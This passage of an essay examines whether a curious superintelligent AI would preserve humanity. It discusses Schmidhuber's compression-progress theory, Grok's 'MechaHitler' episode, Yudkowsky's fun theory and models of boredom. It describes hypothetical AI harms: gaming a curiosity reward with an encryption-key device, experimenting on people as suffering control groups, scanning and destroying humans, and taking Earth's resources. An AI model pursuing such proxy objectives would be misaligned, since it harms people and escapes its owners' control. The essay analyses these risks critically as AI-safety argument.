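4. People will stay interesting for as long as the system exists.

Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be curious about people, but only for a time. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that they would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that made them. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said, and he thought this indifference would give people some protection. The title of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) reflects the early curiosity. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber describes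 the later indifference, saying that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, and that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter.

Schmidhuber remains enthusiastic about curious machines. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) includes artificial curiosity in his work on AI that improves its own learning algorithms. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe identifying promising tasks as a bottleneck for such systems. If they are right, a very capable AI may well be curious, whether or not anyone hopes that curiosity will make it safe.

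### Making a system curious

Alexander doubts that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. They can reward it for acting curious, but many motives would produce the same behaviour. An AI might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since it would then know every fact about what was there.

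xAI's experience with its chatbot, Grok, illustrates the problem. Musk had said from the start that he wanted a truth-seeking AI as well as a curious one. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe what happened in 2025. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that it had been too eager to please, and that changing its instructions hadn't solved the deeper problem.

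Grok is weak evidence about curiosity, because an instruction to a chatbot is much vaguer than a formula for information gain. But an exact formula specifies only what the developers reward, and a system trained on it may still pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it good values, which is the difficulty the plan was meant to avoid.

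### Better uses for the same matter

Even if developers succeeded, being more interesting than Mars wouldn't be enough to protect people, because the system could turn the matter on Earth into something it rated even more interesting.

When Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009, Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an agent that seeks compression progress would do best by building a device that encrypts simple data and then reveals the key. Looks discussed the same weakness. If each key saves a million bits and the device reveals one every second, the agent saves more than 6 billion bits in two hours. A human genome takes only about 6 billion bits to store uncompressed, so no discovery about its structure could save more than that.

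Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would similarly give something people find very boring a higher score than anything they find interesting. His own example is random noise, which is more complex than a human being by some definitions. Measuring progress solves the problem with noise but leaves the problem with the keys.

A defender could choose a measure on which people score higher. Logical depth is promising because human bodies and cultures have a very long history, and a short program would presumably need a long time to reproduce them. A string of encrypted zeros has no such history. But a complete recording of human culture would be about as deep as the culture itself, so a system that valued depth would have a reason to keep the recording but might not need to keep the people.

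### Interesting misery

Even if the system kept people alive, it might not treat them well. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

The statistics of experiments support him. Suppose the system wants to measure how much some hardship changes people's lives, and it has 1,000 people to study. If it subjects *a* of them to the hardship and spares the other *b*, the variance of its estimate is proportional to

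1/a + 1/b

With 500 people in each group, this comes to 0.004. With only ten people in the group that suffers, it is 0.101, about 25 times as large. An experimenter who cared only about precision would therefore make half of all the participants suffer.

A system that maximised suspense would not protect people either, because the most suspenseful century is one in which humanity is as likely as not to die out. If people were 99% sure that their civilisation would survive the century, the variance available to create suspense would be at most 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at even odds.

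The best argument that an optimiser of interestingness would preserve what people value is that free and healthy people do more interesting things. They write operas, start religions and argue about mathematics, while prisoners in a laboratory do little. A system optimising to observe all that people can do might therefore give them wealth and freedom. But it would do so only where freedom was more informative, and war and grief have also produced a great deal of art. The things people value about themselves might not even count as interesting under the system's objective. Alexander imagines a system that rates the way fingerprints form as the most complex thing about people, and grows a trillion fingers in vats.

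### Losing interest

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will lose interest in life. This follows from his theory, in which even beautiful data become boring once the observer has learned their pattern.

Suppose that studying people brings a system 1,000 units of progress in the first year and half as much in each later year. The total can never exceed 2,000 units. If the system could use the same resources to make a steady 10 units of progress a year in some other way, studying people would become the worse option in the eighth year, when it would bring only 7.8 units.

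The best argument for Musk's view is probably that human life is not a fixed body of data. People keep inventing things, so each generation gives the system something new to learn. If that were worth 20 units a year, people would remain more interesting than the alternative indefinitely. The system would also have a reason not to interfere, since people who knew what it was optimising for might invent less.

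But the system might find a way to get the same novelty with fewer resources. Alexander expects it to scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations, many of them crude and limited to the features being studied. The system might keep people alive in case it has misunderstood them, but a good enough scan would weaken that reason.

Schmidhuber's appeal to indifference avoids many of these problems, since a system that isn't interested in people has no reason to experiment on them. He also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the rest of the solar system receives two billion times as much solar energy as Earth, so AIs have good reason to go elsewhere. How much this protects people depends on how the system values extra energy. If its progress grew with the logarithm of its energy supply, then by leaving Earth alone it would give up less than a billionth of what it would gain by doubling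 that supply, and even a faint interest in people would be enough to save them. If its progress grew in proportion to its energy supply, Earth would be worth taking unless people were the best use of it.

The comparison with ants is less comforting than Schmidhuber makes it sound. People haven't killed all the ants, but they do build roads through ant nests. The AIs would also start on Earth, so they might use its resources before they could reach any others.

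Alexander proposes instead building AI that follows orders, at least for now. Its owners could ask it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas a system that was curious from the start might not obey.

### Carving table legs

Interest may still have value even if a curious system would fail to preserve what people value. Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks a good future must contain a lot of it. In 2008 and 2009 he wrote a series of essays on "fun theory", the study of what would make life worth living if technology had removed most hardship.

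*Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with Peer, a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives inside a computer. Peer has written hundreds of comic operas and contributed to group theory. His software has now given him a passion for woodwork, and he has happily carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer feels satisfied, but he learned nothing new from carving the latest leg.

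Yudkowsky's alternative is to keep learning, but he sees a difficulty: "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". Someone who solves her first Rubik's Cube may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, but she can't discover this again on a larger cube. A cleverer person would run out of such lessons sooner, so intelligence might seem bad for fun.

Yudkowsky answers that intelligence also makes new kinds of fun possible. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but they can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube. A mind that can represent problems of N bits can represent 2ᴺ of them. Most will be too easy, too hard or too similar to others, but he thinks that even if the number worth solving grew only as N², there would be more than enough. If doubling N makes a mind learn twice as fast and gives it four times as much to learn, the mind will take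 twice as long to run out. This conclusion depends on those rates, because if the mind learned eight times as fast instead, it would run out in half the time.

Yudkowsky offers the Busy Beaver function as a supply of novelty that never runs out. It gives the longest time that a simple computing machine with a given number of states can run before stopping. For one to four states, the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five, the value is 47,176,870, which mathematicians have confirmed since he wrote. No single method can find all the values, which suggests that larger machines keep doing things that nobody could have learned from smaller ones. Yudkowsky concedes that studying them forever might not be exciting. One reader of his essay couldn't see why solving the latest in a long series of irrelevant maths problems was any better than carving another table leg.

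That objection seems right, though limited. Novelty may be necessary for a good life, but facts aren't worth knowing just because they are new.

### Boredom and efficient search

Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent agent would eventually get bored with table legs, so boredom may need to be built in. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to look for better methods, but once it has found a very good one, it should keep using it.

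A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent has n hours left and can spend each one on a new experience or on its favourite so far. The value of each new experience is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and it never changes. If the favourite is worth b, a new experience costs the agent b − 1/2 in the current hour, on average. It also raises the value of the best available experience by an average of (1 − b)²/2 for the remaining n − 1 hours. The agent should therefore keep exploring only while

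(n − 1)(1 − b)²/2 > b − 1/2

| Hours in the agent's life | Experiences it tries | Share of its life spent on the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | About 100 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | About 1,000 | 99.9% |

A longer life allows for more exploration, but the agent spends a smaller share of that life exploring. With a million hours, it stops exploring when it finds an experience worth about 0.999, then repeats that experience until it dies. Its search has worked correctly, but people would think most of that life was wasted, however good the repeated experience was.

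Yudkowsky concludes that human boredom is a value in its own right and not something that good search automatically produces. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that evolution could have given people boredom because exploring helped their ancestors. But people now want new experiences for their own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they use contraception. Their boredom is also selective. Few people tire of breathing, and few would want to tire of changing their minds in response to evidence. Yet changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make an old video game new. Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes, in activities that can still teach them something.

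Others see boredom as necessary for any agent with limited knowledge. Geana and colleagues propose that it helps an organism decide when to leave familiar options and look for better ones. They also suggest that seeking information is so useful in the long run that it may have acquired a value of its own. Critics of Yudkowsky add that real environments keep changing, especially when agents compete, and that exploring a galaxy would take a very long time. Parrots and dogs suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't, which fits the idea that boredom helps animals that have to learn a lot.

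The model supports part of this criticism, because it shows that curiosity doesn't have to fade in a changing world. Suppose the agent lives indefinitely, but each hour its favourite has a 1% chance of becoming worthless. It should then accept anything worth more than about 0.91, and it will spend about a tenth of its life looking for replacements.

Even if a capable agent were curious, it would be curious about whatever served its goal. A paperclip manufacturer in a competitive market might never stop looking for better ways to bend wire, yet have no use for comic operas. A powerful enough agent could also remove the need to explore by eliminating its competitors and keeping its surroundings stable. The critics show that capable agents will often explore, but not that they will want the kind of variety people want.

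Some people doubt that even humans want so much variety. Many people play the same racing game thousands of times, and strawberries taste good again after six months. If repetition is a problem only because it bores people, we could edit boredom out of them. *against against boredom* replies that this would improve their feelings without improving their well-being, and that it would be better to fill the world with interesting things, just as it is better to prevent painful events than to remove the ability to feel pain. Someone who thinks well-being consists entirely of pleasant feelings won't accept this, and would presumably see nothing wrong with Peer altering himself to enjoy making table legs.

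### A world tuned for discovery

A world could be designed to give its inhabitants as much compression progress as possible. Its designer would ban devices that reveal secret keys. New patterns would appear every day in the weather, the music and the layout of the streets, and each inhabitant could work them out with a little effort. Nobody would ever have to do repetitive work, such as carving identical table legs.

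A world designed to maximise interestingness would be a pleasant place to spend a holiday, and in some ways better than the real world. But a woman who has been married for forty years knows her husband well, so the designer would replace him with a stranger, from whom she could learn more. Nursing a sick friend would have no value unless the illness followed an interesting pattern. Such an illness would raise the world's score, because the formula has no term for pain.

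Compression progress also doesn't depend on whether the observer feels anything, so a world of unconscious programs that learned faster than people would score higher than a world of people.

To maximise the total, the designer would also have a reason to remove inhabitants when their learning slowed and bring in beginners. A thousand newcomers to the clock channel would together score 985,000 bits just by noticing that it alternates, while a thousand people who already knew this would score nothing. Maximising the average instead would not protect slow learners.

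A defender could add terms for love, health and consciousness to the objective. Schmidhuber's agent in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* can add external rewards to its reward for compression progress. But then those terms, rather than interestingness, would protect what people value, and someone would have to specify them, which Musk hoped to avoid.

Yudkowsky argues that leaving out even one human value could ruin the future. Without boredom, a civilisation might replay its best moment forever. If it valued the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, its members could feel like great scientists while learning nothing. If it didn't value consciousness, it might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. The tuned world, by contrast, keeps only one value. It doesn't seem completely worthless, at least if its inhabitants are conscious, so Yudkowsky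 may exaggerate how much a single omission destroys. But an optimiser would have no reason to stop at a pleasant version of that world.

### Counting variety separately

Perhaps interestingness should be one value among several. A 2026 proposal would count the variety of a world separately from the average welfare of the people in it.

The proposal starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten billion people with a welfare of 90 each have a total welfare of 900 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion. Anyone who cares only about the total should therefore prefer the second world, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. He described the lives in that world as consisting of muzak and potatoes, which makes them monotonous as well as barely worth living. According to the proposal, most of the repugnance comes from the monotony.

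To separate the two, compare a hundred thousand monks in permanent bliss with a galaxy of rival dynasties. The galaxy has great art, love affairs and intrigue, but also slavery and war, and its average welfare is only slightly above zero. The proposal predicts that most people would rather the galaxy existed, even if they wouldn't choose to live there. In symbols, they would be judging a world by something like

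value = average welfare + λ × variety

where λ is the weight they give to variety. If the monks score 9 for welfare and 1 for variety, and the galaxy scores 1 and 9, the galaxy is better whenever λ is greater than 1.

Someone who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants could object that a separate term for interestingness isn't needed, because people want interesting lives. The proposal's answer is that people often don't know what will interest them until they encounter it. That is true, but it shows only that such preferences are hard to measure.

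The more serious objection is that the two worlds look different to spectators and to inhabitants. Readers can enjoy a war novel without being shot at, and slaves in the galaxy would supply much of the drama that makes it attractive to others. The proposal acknowledges that someone in severe pain would gladly choose boredom, and that interest doesn't justify the suffering in the world today. But under the formula, enough variety can outweigh any amount of misery, unless λ is zero or a further rule limits how badly anyone's life can go.
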